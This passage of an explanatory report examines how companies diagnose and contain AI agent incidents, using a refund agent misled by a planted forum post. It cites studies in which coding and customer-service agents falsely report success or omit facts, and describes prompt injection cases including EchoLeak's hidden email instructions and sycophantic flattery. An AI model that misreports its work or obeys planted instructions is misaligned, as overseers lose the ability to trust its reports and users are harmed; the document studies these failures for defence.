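| AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, by severity | 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery |

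The Article 73 deadlines in the table come from Sidhu and colleagues. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. That deadline probably comes from the Code, because the summary also includes the Code's requirements for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

Of these rules, only the Code is described by its interpreters as explicitly requiring root cause analysis. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists this analysis among the required contents of a report, along with the timeline, the harm, the chain of events and the model's involvement.

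Most of the EU duties depend on how bad the harm was and whether the AI system led to it. A death counts whether it came from an error, drift, a conflict or an attack. The exception is the five-day deadline, which applies only if there was a security breach. According to act legal, reasonable suspicion that the system led to the harm is enough for the 2-day and 10-day deadlines, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives a similar test for infrastructure disruption under the Code.

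In California, the cause matters more. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or bodily injury. The clause on models that deceive their developers requires no injury, but it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to draw it out. The developer therefore has to decide whether the model deceived it or merely made a mistake to know whether it must report. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that took three weeks to decide could argue that it discovered the incident only when it decided.

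Even the simpler tests need interpretation. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, says the AI Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, which is one reason the Commission drafted guidance. The deadlines still give people time to decide the cause. A company has to establish the harm and its likely link to the AI system within days, but under the Code it can file the final report up to 60 days after the incident is over. The retailer probably doesn't have to file any of these reports, since a refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk and the retailer does not develop frontier models.

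### Slow, tired and inconsistent

Supporters of automation reply that people are poor at this work. They can point to the 2019 breach at Capital One, a US bank, which the Coalition for Secure AI uses as a case study. An intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall and took records on more than 106 million people from the bank's cloud storage. The bank had logs of the activity, but nobody acted on them, and it learned of the breach from an outsider. The breach is strong evidence for automatic alerts but weaker evidence for automatic diagnosis, because the bank's staff never had an alert to judge.

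Fatigue is a common complaint. According to Naveed and colleagues, practitioners still report false and badly prioritised alerts, and adding monitors or making them more sensitive often increases manual work without improving the response. AI safety incidents can also expose responders to disturbing content. Microsoft recommends scheduled rotation, breaks and peer mentoring to protect responders' wellbeing and sustain their judgement, though it accepts that these reduce the team's capacity. Neither source measures how often a tired responder names the wrong cause.

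Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes on that assumption. Some of this disagreement comes from overlapping categories rather than carelessness. Software can also be inconsistent. LegalZoom found that its agent gave several answers to one incident.

A company can measure how consistent its own staff are before it compares them with software. It could give a hundred closed cases to two responders working separately, with the original verdicts removed, and count how often they name the same cause. If they agree on only seventy, software that agrees with either responder on seventy matches that person about as often as a colleague would. The company would still need cases with a known cause to find out whose answers were right.

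## The case against giving each incident one cause

Two responders who name different causes for the same incident can both be right. In the refund case, one might write "attack" because a fraudster planted the forum post, and the other might write "error" because the agent should never have taken a forum post for company policy. Some researchers argue that incidents have chains of causes and that a single label identifies only one link, so they consider "error, drift, conflict or attack?" a badly posed question, whoever answers it.

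The four labels also describe different aspects of an incident. "Attack" refers to somebody's intent and "drift" to a change over time, so both can apply to the same refund.

An incident can have more than one root cause. If a root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the incident, an incident that needed three conditions has three root causes. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing failures in groups of AI agents, draws on public accident records, including some of machines that started up during maintenance. In those records, every accident with several failures was conjunctive, meaning the failures did harm only in combination. The records also contain eleven single command errors, compared with six accidents in the mixed conjunctive group, so naming a single cause is sometimes enough.

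The definition also fails when either of two factors alone would have caused the incident. If the eligibility rule said 300 days and the forum post was also there, correcting only one of them would not have stopped the refunds, so the incident would have no root cause under this definition.

### A chain with three kinds of link

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows its approach from industries such as aviation, where investigators trace a crash from the pilot's mistake back through supervision to the organisation. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds.

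System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's inputs and passes its outputs to tools. Contextual factors come from the particular deployment: the task, the tools and the information the agent reads. Cognitive errors are failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a course of action or carry it out. The term describes observable behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind. These errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors.

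In the refund case, the planted post worked because of several other faults, and each kind of fault leaves its own evidence. The refund tool accepted orders of any age, though company policy never allows a refund after day 30. The scaffolding passed forum text to the model without indicating that outsiders could write it. The model wrongly treated a stranger's post as an instruction from the retailer.

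| Kind of factor | In the refund case | Records an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| System | Scaffolding that does not mark forum text as untrusted | System prompt, scaffolding logs, design documents, change logs |
| Contextual | The planted post; a refund tool with overly wide permissions | Customers' messages, the forum page as the agent read it, the tool's version, permissions and state |
| Cognitive | The model takes the post for company policy | Reasoning traces, outputs and tool calls |

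Reasoning traces and tool calls can help with all three kinds, though a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money.

They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. They could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. "Attack" is a correct label for EchoLeak, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which of these failures to fix.

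Chains of causes also occur without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several training changes had each looked beneficial but might together have caused the flattery. If so, no single change caused the problem.

The three kinds of factor can overlap. Ezell and colleagues say that a factor can be both system and contextual, and advise filing it under whichever kind helps people find a fix. This is sensible for one investigation but makes causes harder to count across many. Ezell and colleagues don't test whether investigators who use the framework find causes that others miss.

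### How existing schemes record causes

Outsiders who study AI incidents rarely see any logs. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a scheme for these outsiders called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Annotators read the public reports in the AI Incident Database and label the system's purpose, such as translation, and how it worked. They then look up similar past incidents and use their own expertise to infer the technical causes, such as concept drift or unrepresentative data. GMF lets annotators assign any number of causes to an incident. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if their confidence is only above average.

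The first 41 incidents averaged 3.78 technical causes each. Across all labels for causes, goals and methods, 48.68% were known and the rest were potential. The goal is nearly always known, and each incident had on average 1.20 goals and 2.43 methods. If every goal was known, only about 39% of the other labels were. The 3.78 average therefore counts plausible causes, many of them unconfirmed. Looking up earlier cases could also make a popular explanation look more common than it is.

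Cause labels can still be imprecise even when an incident is allowed several of them. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. Both could be labelled "distribution shift", though one involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign.

MIT's causal taxonomy is much stricter. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies 1,725 risks from 74 documents by whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each question gets exactly one answer, with "other" for anything mixed or unclear. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies reality, because many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together. Their "other" category covers 21% of the risks. They designed the taxonomy for risks, but according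 to Sidhu and colleagues, MIT's AI Incident Tracker also uses it for incidents.

For the refunds, the MIT questions separate the fraudster from the other causes but group the mistyped rule with the clash between the finance and retention teams. A coder would probably label both as human, unintentional and after deployment, though they need different fixes. For the forum post, the coder would have to choose between the fraudster who wrote it and the agent that obeyed it, or else use "other".

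Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, propose a reporting scheme for AI security incidents that makes intent a separate question. The person filing a report must say whether there is evidence that someone purposely caused the incident by targeting the system's security. Half of the experts they interviewed wanted reports to include this. Their sample answers include a yes for an attacker who altered an input until it passed a security check, and a no for a user who did not know that the system had no training on a certain disease.

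The scheme also separates incidents from vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that make them possible. An incident can stem from several vulnerabilities, each of which can lead to other incidents. The retailer could link Tuesday's refunds to both the refund tool's permissions and the unmarked forum text, and use the same two records for any later incident.

But a missing record can be mistaken for evidence of innocence. Without a copy of the forum post, the clerk cannot report any evidence of intent, but that doesn't show there was none. The scheme is now the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. The scheme does not yet cover AI agents, but Bieringer and colleagues are working on an extension.

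### The responder has to do something first

Responders can reply that they need to know what to do next, and that a single label suggests a repair even though it may leave things out. Ezell and colleagues list 46 possible factors in their appendix, and an engineer cannot investigate them all at once while the company is losing money.

Sidhu and colleagues note that reporters using the European Commission's template give the "likely cause" at first and definitive root causes in the final report. Under the OECD's framework, reporters distinguish a direct cause from a contributing factor.

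Researchers who build tests for automated diagnosis also disagree about whether to give each incident one cause. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failures in groups of AI agents, three annotators discussed each case until they agreed on one responsible agent and one decisive step. This gives each case a single correct answer, but it hides any reasonable disagreement the annotators started with.

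*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival benchmark that preserves experts' disagreements about which step caused a failure. One analyst may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another would have accepted starting with code, so they blame different steps. Expert annotators differed in up to about 60% of cases. The benchmark therefore lets each of three experts mark as many steps as they like, then ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them. Steps that all three blame get the highest priority for repair.

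This shows that a ranking does not require a single cause. However, the share of experts who blame a step measures how widely they agree that it was a mistake, not how much harm fixing that step would prevent.

Engineers can also work down a list of competing explanations. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces such a list for failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Several AI analysts investigate a failure separately, and an explanation ranks higher if more of them reach it. In one case, a truck briefly exceeded a speed limit, which switched off its search for dangerous terrain, so it did not detect a drop-off. Only one analyst worked this out, so the explanation ranked third, but an engineer would still have reached it after checking two others.

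The evidence that the ranking helps is mixed. Two experts judged the top three explanations for each of 12 incidents. One accepted at least one explanation in nine incidents. In seven of those, the expert accepted the top-ranked explanation, compared with 4.7 expected by chance. The other expert accepted an explanation in only four incidents, and the ranking did no better than chance in matching that expert's judgments.

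### Several labels, each with a probability

Estimating separately how likely each cause is to have contributed could satisfy both sides. The probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. If they had to, a higher figure for "attack" would force a lower one for "error".

Suppose an investigating agent has read the retailer's logs by Tuesday noon. It finds that the customer-service agent read the forum post before 37 of the 41 late refunds. The other four customers had threatened to leave. Its report might look like this, with invented figures:

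| Possible contributor | Label | Probability that it contributed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool accepts orders of any age | Error | Known | The tool's settings |
| Agent took the forum post for policy | Error | 95% | It read the post before 37 of the refunds |
| Someone planted the post deliberately | Attack | 70% | A new forum account posted it; the moderators have yet to reply |
| Retention team's instruction overrode the return window | Conflict | 60% | Four customers threatened to leave |
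| Agent was lenient with imported accounts | Drift | 5% | Only two recipients had imported accounts |
| Someone mistyped the eligibility rule | Error | 1% | The rule still says 30 days, and nobody has edited it |

Three of the four labels are more likely than not. The report also records that the agent almost certainly obeyed the post but that the post may have been a moderator's honest mistake, a distinction that a single label would lose.

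To decide what to do first, the retailer also needs to know what each action costs. Suppose the late refunds lose $400 an hour. Pausing all refunds would stop the loss but cost $250 an hour in extra work and annoyed customers. Disconnecting the forum search would cost $20 an hour. If the post was responsible for the 37 refunds, disconnecting the search would cut the loss to about $39 an hour; otherwise the loss would stay at $400. With a 95% chance that the post was responsible, disconnecting the search is the better choice, because its expected cost is about $77 an hour, including the $20, compared with $250 for pausing refunds.

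It would still be the better choice at 60%. Pausing all refunds becomes cheaper only if the probability falls below about 47%, so a rough estimate is enough. This first step is the same whether or not the post was deliberate. Intent matters for later steps, such as searching for other planted posts, but saving a copy of the post takes almost no effort and is worth doing even if an attack is unlikely.

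The most likely cause may not point to the best lasting repair. If the refund tool rejected orders outside the return window, it would block late refunds caused by the forum post, the retention team's instruction or the imported accounts. It would miss those caused by the typing mistake if it read the limit from the same faulty rule. Investigators can see this repair more easily if they look at the whole chain.

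Meaningful probabilities are hard to get. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses failures in Kubernetes, software for running applications across many servers. A prototype reported the model's own confidence, but its developers found the scores uncalibrated and inconsistent between runs of the same scenario. They replaced the scores with a label calculated from the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources consulted, such as runbooks and past incidents. The label reflects how well the investigation went, but an investigation that goes well can still reach the wrong cause.

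Asking a model the same question several times does not solve the problem either. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested whether language models can recognise direct causal links and found that they often report links that do not exist. The paper treats agreement between repeated answers as a sign of stability rather than a calibrated probability of being right. In a report like the retailer's, false links could fill the table with contributors that had nothing to do with the refunds.

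A company can check its probabilities against closed cases whose causes it has established, but it needs many such cases. Even with 50 causes that it rated 90% likely, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. With two incidents a month and one such cause in each, the retailer would need about two years to collect 50. Until then, it could rank the causes and mark them "known" or "potential", as GMF does, instead of giving probabilities it can't yet check.

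## Confirming an alert and deciding when to act

The probabilities in the retailer's table concern the cause of refunds that the clerk had already confirmed. An incident team usually starts with only an alert and must first find out whether anything went wrong. This is hard even with a very accurate monitor, because real incidents are rare.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 100,000 customer sessions a month, and 10 of them contain a real incident. A monitor that reads every session catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions. It raises 9 true alerts, plus about 100 false ones from the other 99,990 sessions. Only about 8% of its alerts (9 out of 109) are true, even though it clears 99.9% of harmless sessions.

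A second check can greatly increase the share of alerts that are true. Suppose it looks only at those 109 alerts, keeps 90% of the true ones and lets through 5% of the false ones. About 8 true alerts and 5 false ones remain, so the true share rises to about 62%. But the two checks together miss about two of the ten incidents, while the monitor alone missed one. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI providers already layer their checks this way. Fast filters screen traffic as it arrives, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and other monitors periodically go through the stored logs.

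The 62% figure depends on the second check making its mistakes independently of the first, which is doubtful if both are copies of one model reading the same transcript. If the second check let through half of the false alerts, the share would be about 14%.

The calculation also depends on the rate of real incidents, which the retailer can only estimate. If there were one real incident in 100,000 sessions, fewer than 1% of the first monitor's alerts would be true.

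Published false-alarm rates are often the share of alerts that are false, whereas the 0.1% above is the share of harmless sessions that trigger an alert. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that 11.0% of incident tickets raised by monitors of generative AI services at Microsoft were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services. Measured the same way, the retailer's monitor would have a false-alarm rate of 92%.

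One likely reason for the gap is that many of Microsoft's monitors track groups of calls rather than single sessions. An example monitor in the study raises an alert only if more than 4% of a service's calls fail over 60 minutes. An average over many calls varies less than the result of one conversation, so it produces fewer false alarms. But a fault that spoiled 2% of conversations would not trigger this monitor.

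### The incidents that monitors miss

Chen and colleagues also found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. They collected hundreds of thousands of generative AI tickets from June 2020 to February 2024, and an equal number from other services. They then labeled the symptoms, causes and fixes of a smaller set of severe incidents by hand.

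The paper gives several reasons for the difference. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned an answer without any error, but the answer was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. For example, a worn-out graphics processor can make a model produce gibberish. Users often had to report these failures.

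The 38.3% figure is only a rough estimate of how much monitors miss. The true share could be higher, because incidents that nobody noticed have no tickets. It could also be lower, because some people may have filed tickets just before a monitor would have fired. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, and monitoring has probably improved since then.

Even so, a retailer that investigates only what its dashboard flags will miss incidents that its customers could have reported. Complaints also deserve attention because they are often right. For generative AI services, 6.6% of the incidents that people reported were false alarms, a lower rate than for incidents that monitors reported. For other services, the monitors' false-alarm rate was slightly lower than people's.

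### Running it again

Engineers can try to confirm a complaint by repeating the request, but rare failures take many reruns to catch, as they do when testing a repair. If the agent fails in 2% of runs, engineers need about 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once (0.98 to the power 149 is just under 5%). For a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, they need about 3,000. The reruns can happen in parallel, but they require a copy of the refund tool that moves no money.

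A clean result also means little if conditions have changed since the complaint. Chen and colleagues studied severe incidents, excluding false alarms, and found that 19.7% ended without anyone fixing them, for instance because the service retried its calls until they worked. An engineer who replayed one of these incidents an hour later might well find nothing and close the case, even though the incident was real.

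If the failure reappears in a rerun, the engineer learns that the agent can fail in this way. Records are better than reruns for finding out whether it did so on Tuesday, and for which customers.

### The agent's word, the trace and the ledger

The weakest record is the agent's own account of what it did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers. In 37.24% of them, at least one claim contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond what those records supported.

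Many of the false claims came from agents that had done real work. One agent pushed a fix and said the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version, and the new one had not started. Another agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place. If a responder had asked either agent for proof, they would have received a real test result that did not support the agent's claim.

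Agents also leave things out of their reports. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) found that a reader could learn 52.0% of the tested facts about the state of the task from the agent's reports, while the agent could supply 93.6% when asked directly. Questioning the agent is therefore worthwhile, but the responder has to know what to ask.

The next kind of evidence is the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. Companies often have a second model read the trace and judge whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested such judges on "false success", where an agent claims to have finished a task but the database shows otherwise. The main dataset was 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which the agents failed 1,730 times. On airline and retail tasks, they claimed success in nearly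 half of their failures.

Five models then judged a sample of the conversations under several sets of instructions. Advani scored each judge by how often it found a random false success more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full specification of the task. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. In a second benchmark, the agents wrote no closing message and the judges saw only a list of calls to apps. The best judge there scored 0.54 at telling false successes from failures that the agent had admitted.

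A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than the judges, scoring 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not seen. But it needs training examples with known outcomes, and Advani recommends using it to decide which conversations to check first rather than to make the final decision.

Those judges were models from 2025 or earlier. Yang and colleagues had better results with a newer one, GPT-6 Astra. Their detector splits a report into separate claims and checks each against the trace for the kinds of false claim they had catalogued. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. How a company instructs its judge evidently matters a lot, because when they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful.

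The two studies measure different things, however. Yang and colleagues' annotators decided which claims were unfaithful by reading the records of the work, so the detector's score shows how well it can tell whether those records support a claim. The records may be incomplete or false. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, points out that an attacker may try to hide evidence of the attack, which leaves investigators unsure whether they can trust the logs.

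The strongest evidence is usually a check by ordinary code of what actually changed in the files, accounts or messages. Advani's benchmarks establish the truth in this way, by comparing the state of the database after each task with the state that the task required. Nobody writes down the correct final state for every conversation in a live service, but a company can write rules that every final state must obey. The retailer needs two:

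- every refund falls within 30 days of delivery;
- every message that tells a customer about a refund has a matching payment in the ledger.

A query that checked the first rule would have found all forty-one late refunds as soon as it ran, and a fake staff notice could not have changed the result. The query should take the 30-day limit from the written policy, not from the agent's own eligibility rule.

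Code can check only what someone has written a rule for, and it is of little use for judging whether medical advice was sound. An agent can also reach the correct final state through a bad process. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes on a related benchmark broke procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. An agent that refunds the right amount without checking who is asking would pass both of the retailer's rules, so the trace is still needed to catch the error.

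Letting someone check the results may also make agents' reports more accurate. In Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the result independently, false success made up only 3% of failures. Telecom was the only domain in the study with such a check, so something else about its tasks could explain the low share.

### Acting before the diagnosis

A team can act on an alert before it has finished confirming the incident. Containment is worthwhile if the probability that the incident is real, multiplied by the loss containment would avoid, exceeds the cost of containment. Suppose pausing the refund tool costs the retailer $2,000 in delays and extra work, and would avoid a loss of $50,000 if the incident is real. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability is above $2,000 divided by $50,000, or 4%. A single alert from the first monitor has an 8% chance of being true,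 which is enough to justify the pause.

This means pausing refunds 109 times a month, about 100 of them unnecessarily. On these figures the retailer would still save money, because the pauses would cost $218,000 and avoid losses of $450,000. It would save more by running the second check first, because it would then pause only about 13 times, at a cost of about $26,000, and still avoid losses of $405,000. The advantage shrinks if money goes out while the check runs. If more than about 36% of the loss would occur before the check finished, pausing immediately would save more.

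The calculation should include only the loss that a pause would prevent. This excludes refunds already sent, and if a pause would stop only half of the remaining loss, the threshold doubles to 8%. If there are fewer than about five real incidents in 100,000 sessions, the chance that an alert from the first monitor is true drops below the original 4% threshold, and the retailer should wait for the second check. When people could be injured, someone has to decide how much weight to give the harm, and any reasonable weight makes the threshold very low.

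Engineers often work this way without doing the calculation. In Microsoft's severe generative AI incidents, 22.4% of fixes were improvised measures to relieve the symptom quickly, and another 15.2% reversed a recent change. For example, when one customer's requests overloaded a service, engineers temporarily limited how fast that customer could send them. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of these incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes changed code. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the time it takes to write, test and release a change.

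Containment can make the agent's own reports less reliable. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. A retailer that revokes the refund tool and has staff handle refunds instead creates much the same conditions. It should check what the agent tells customers during the pause, because the agent may tell some that their money is on its way when nobody has sent it.

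### Building the response into the agent

Software can also contain the incident. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes Agent Incident Response, a framework that builds detection, containment and recovery into the loop in which an agent plans a step, calls a tool and reads the result. Each rule in the framework has a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in plain English, and a remedy.

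After every tool call, the agent finds the rules that name that tool. It inspects its environment and recent history, then decides whether any of their checks describes what just happened. If one does, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans before they run.

In one example, an agent that is supposed to report on a computer's configuration copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The agent can contain the incident by deleting the copy and confirming that no other sensitive files remain exposed. It doesn't need a diagnosis to do this, because these steps work equally well whether it misjudged the request or followed a planted instruction.

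Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on agents that wrote code, did household tasks in a simulator or used a web browser, all running on GPT-5. They gave the agents risky tasks, judged by hand whether the agent had caused an incident in each one, and counted only the tasks where it had.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Time to check | Time to carry out the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |
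| Household | 143 | 143 | 9 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 12 seconds | 26 seconds |

Detection was weakest for subtle faults in code. AIR caught 22 of 30 cases of biased code and 19 of 30 in which the code failed to handle unexpected values. Where a remedy was possible, it worked more than 90% of the time. When the agents had to invent a remedy instead of using one written in advance, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the household agent and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent.

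Xiao and colleagues did not measure remediation for 18 of the 25 kinds of coding incident because the harm was irreversible. AIR checks for incidents only after the tool call, when the agent may have already deleted the file or posted it online. The rules AIR adds after an incident can still prevent a repeat. In a sample of 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. The agent faced the same tasks each time, so this is better evidence about repeated failures than about new ones.

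The tests also favoured AIR because the researchers wrote the rules by hand from the benchmarks' own lists of risks, so they knew in advance what was likely to go wrong. A company has no such list for failures it hasn't anticipated. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from examples, detection of coding incidents fell to about 85%.

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe household and browser tasks, but that is too few tasks to tell us much about a busy service. The result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, which would mean about 3,500 false alarms in the retailer's 100,000 sessions. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe tasks without a false alarm. The checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

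The agent also judges its own conduct. Suppose the retailer wrote a rule that has the agent check, after every refund, whether it has broken the returns policy. An agent that believed the fake staff notice would think the return window was suspended, so it could conclude that it had followed the policy. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest passing low-confidence cases to a person or a separate checker. For a rule as simple as the return window, the retailer would do better to have ordinary code compare the dates.

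### Actions that still need a cause

A pause is easy to justify on weak evidence because the retailer can undo it. Switching the agent back on is riskier, and whether it is safe usually depends on what went wrong. After an attack, for example, it depends on where the attacker's changes are stored. Dehghantanha lists what can persist after different kinds of attack, and each calls for a different clean-up.

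| Route of attack | Where it persists | What to do before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a message to the agent | The current session | End the session |
| Planted documents | The search index | Remove the documents and rebuild the index |
| Writable memory | The agent's memory | Save a copy as evidence, then remove the false entries |
| Access tokens with overly broad permissions | The token | Revoke it and issue a narrower one |
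| A compromised plug-in or other component | The channel that delivers updates | Replace the component and block its updates |

Restarting the agent would fix only the first of these. If the forum post is still in the search index, the next customer who asks about returns could set off the same refunds.

The retailer also needs to know the cause before it retrains the agent, so that it doesn't use wrong past decisions as examples of correct ones. It needs to know the cause before trying to recover the money too, because it might demand repayment from a fraudster but would probably let honest customers keep refunds that its own agent had offered them. The retailer could not justify accusing someone of fraud because of an alert with an 8% chance of being true, even if the letter cost little to send.

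The retailer may be able to let the agent resume other refunds before the investigation ends, once the refund tool rejects late orders. That limit would not stop a planted instruction from making the agent do something else, such as reveal another customer's address. The retailer would still need to find out whether there had been an attack before restoring the agent's access to customer records.

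## Telling drift from attack in data

Unlike the attacker in the refund case, who left a forum post, some attackers leave only a change in the data. For example, a fraudster might buy a few hundred old customer accounts and request a refund through each. No single request looks odd, but the mix of requests changes, much as it would if the retailer had gained a few hundred honest customers. Many companies run software called drift detectors that detects such changes, but finding out who or what caused them is much harder.

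### How drift detectors work

In input drift, the mix of cases changes but the correct answer to each case stays the same. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which studies filters that detect attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules, assumes this kind of drift, in which people's prompts change over time but a malicious prompt stays malicious. In concept drift, the correct answer itself changes. If the retailer extends its return window to 60 days, a refund on day 45 used to be a mistake and is now correct. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that this can happen while the inputs look the same, which makes concept drift harder to observe and more damaging.

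The simplest detectors compare recent inputs with a reference set. A common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets. The inputs don't have to be labeled, so the comparison can run immediately, but it also reacts to changes that don't affect the model's decisions.

Other detectors track how often the model is wrong. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) raises an alarm when the error rate climbs. A variant called EDDM measures the distance between consecutive errors, which makes it more sensitive to gradual changes. Both need the correct answers, and the retailer may not learn that a refund was fraudulent until weeks later.

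A detector can also watch the cases near the decision boundary, where the model only slightly favors one answer over another. Sethi and Kantardzic's MD3 detector, described in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), tracks how many cases fall in this region. A sudden increase suggests that the model is receiving a new kind of input. MD3 can raise an alarm without being given the correct answers, and it ignores changes among cases the model classifies with high confidence.

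None of these methods identifies the cause of a change, which may be neither drift nor an attack. Naveed and colleagues note that errors in data preparation can pass unnoticed into a model that is otherwise working properly. If an import script filled in the wrong opening dates, thousands of the retailer's accounts could suddenly look older than they are.

### One score, two causes

Analysts often summarise input drift with the population stability index. They sort cases into bins, then multiply the change in each bin's share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one. The index is the sum of these products. Here is the calculation for the retailer's refund requests, sorted by the age of the customer's account:

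| Age of account | Last month | This month | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 |
| 1 to 5 years | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 5 years | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |

The index is about 0.063. Suppose requests rose from 1,000 to 1,250, with 75 of the extra requests coming from accounts one to five years old and 175 from older ones. Those requests could have come from customers of the rival that the retailer bought, or from a fraudster who had bought 250 accounts of the same ages. The bins and the index would be identical in both cases.

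By a common rule of thumb, a score below 0.1 is too small to matter, so the retailer would ignore a month in which a fifth of all requests might be fraudulent. The change is too large to be noise, since random variation between two samples of this size would give a score of only about 0.004 on average.

### When the data leave the odds unchanged

By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the data if there was an attack, divided by their probability if there was only drift. Suppose one in ten past shifts of this kind came from an attack, so the odds start at 1 to 9. If a fraudster and the rival's customers were equally likely to produce these bins, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. More capable software can't separate the two causes any better using only the same bins.

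More detailed data may have a different ratio, because some attacks leave marks that ordinary change does not. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies images that attackers have altered very slightly to make a classifier misread them. Inside the classifier, the features of these images have an abnormal spread and are less stable under random noise. USAD tests a batch of images for both signs. With only ten images in a batch, it caught nearly every medium-strength attack. Its design also limits how often it wrongly flags unaltered images, provided they come from the same distribution as its reference set. But Zhou and colleagues warn that a harmless change in the same features could also set it off, because the test only checks whether two distributions are equal.

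A fraudster with real accounts doesn't have to leave such marks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who adapt their transactions to match legitimate ones, so the inputs look normal while the model's decisions get worse. In the extreme case Sethi and Kantardzic discuss, the attacker imitates honest cases so well that no model can separate the two groups using the existing features. The company then has to collect a new kind of information.

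Researchers mostly classify drift by what changed in the data, not by intent. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists adversarial alterations and changes of background or sensor as examples of the same type of shift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) argues that the usual definition of concept drift doesn't show which part of the data-generating process has changed, and proposes five types based on causal origin. These types would help an engineer locate a change, but an attacker could probably cause more than one of the five.

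The vulnerability database AVID lists drift under performance and data poisoning under security, so whoever files a report has to determine the cause first. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these categories.

### Change aimed at the model

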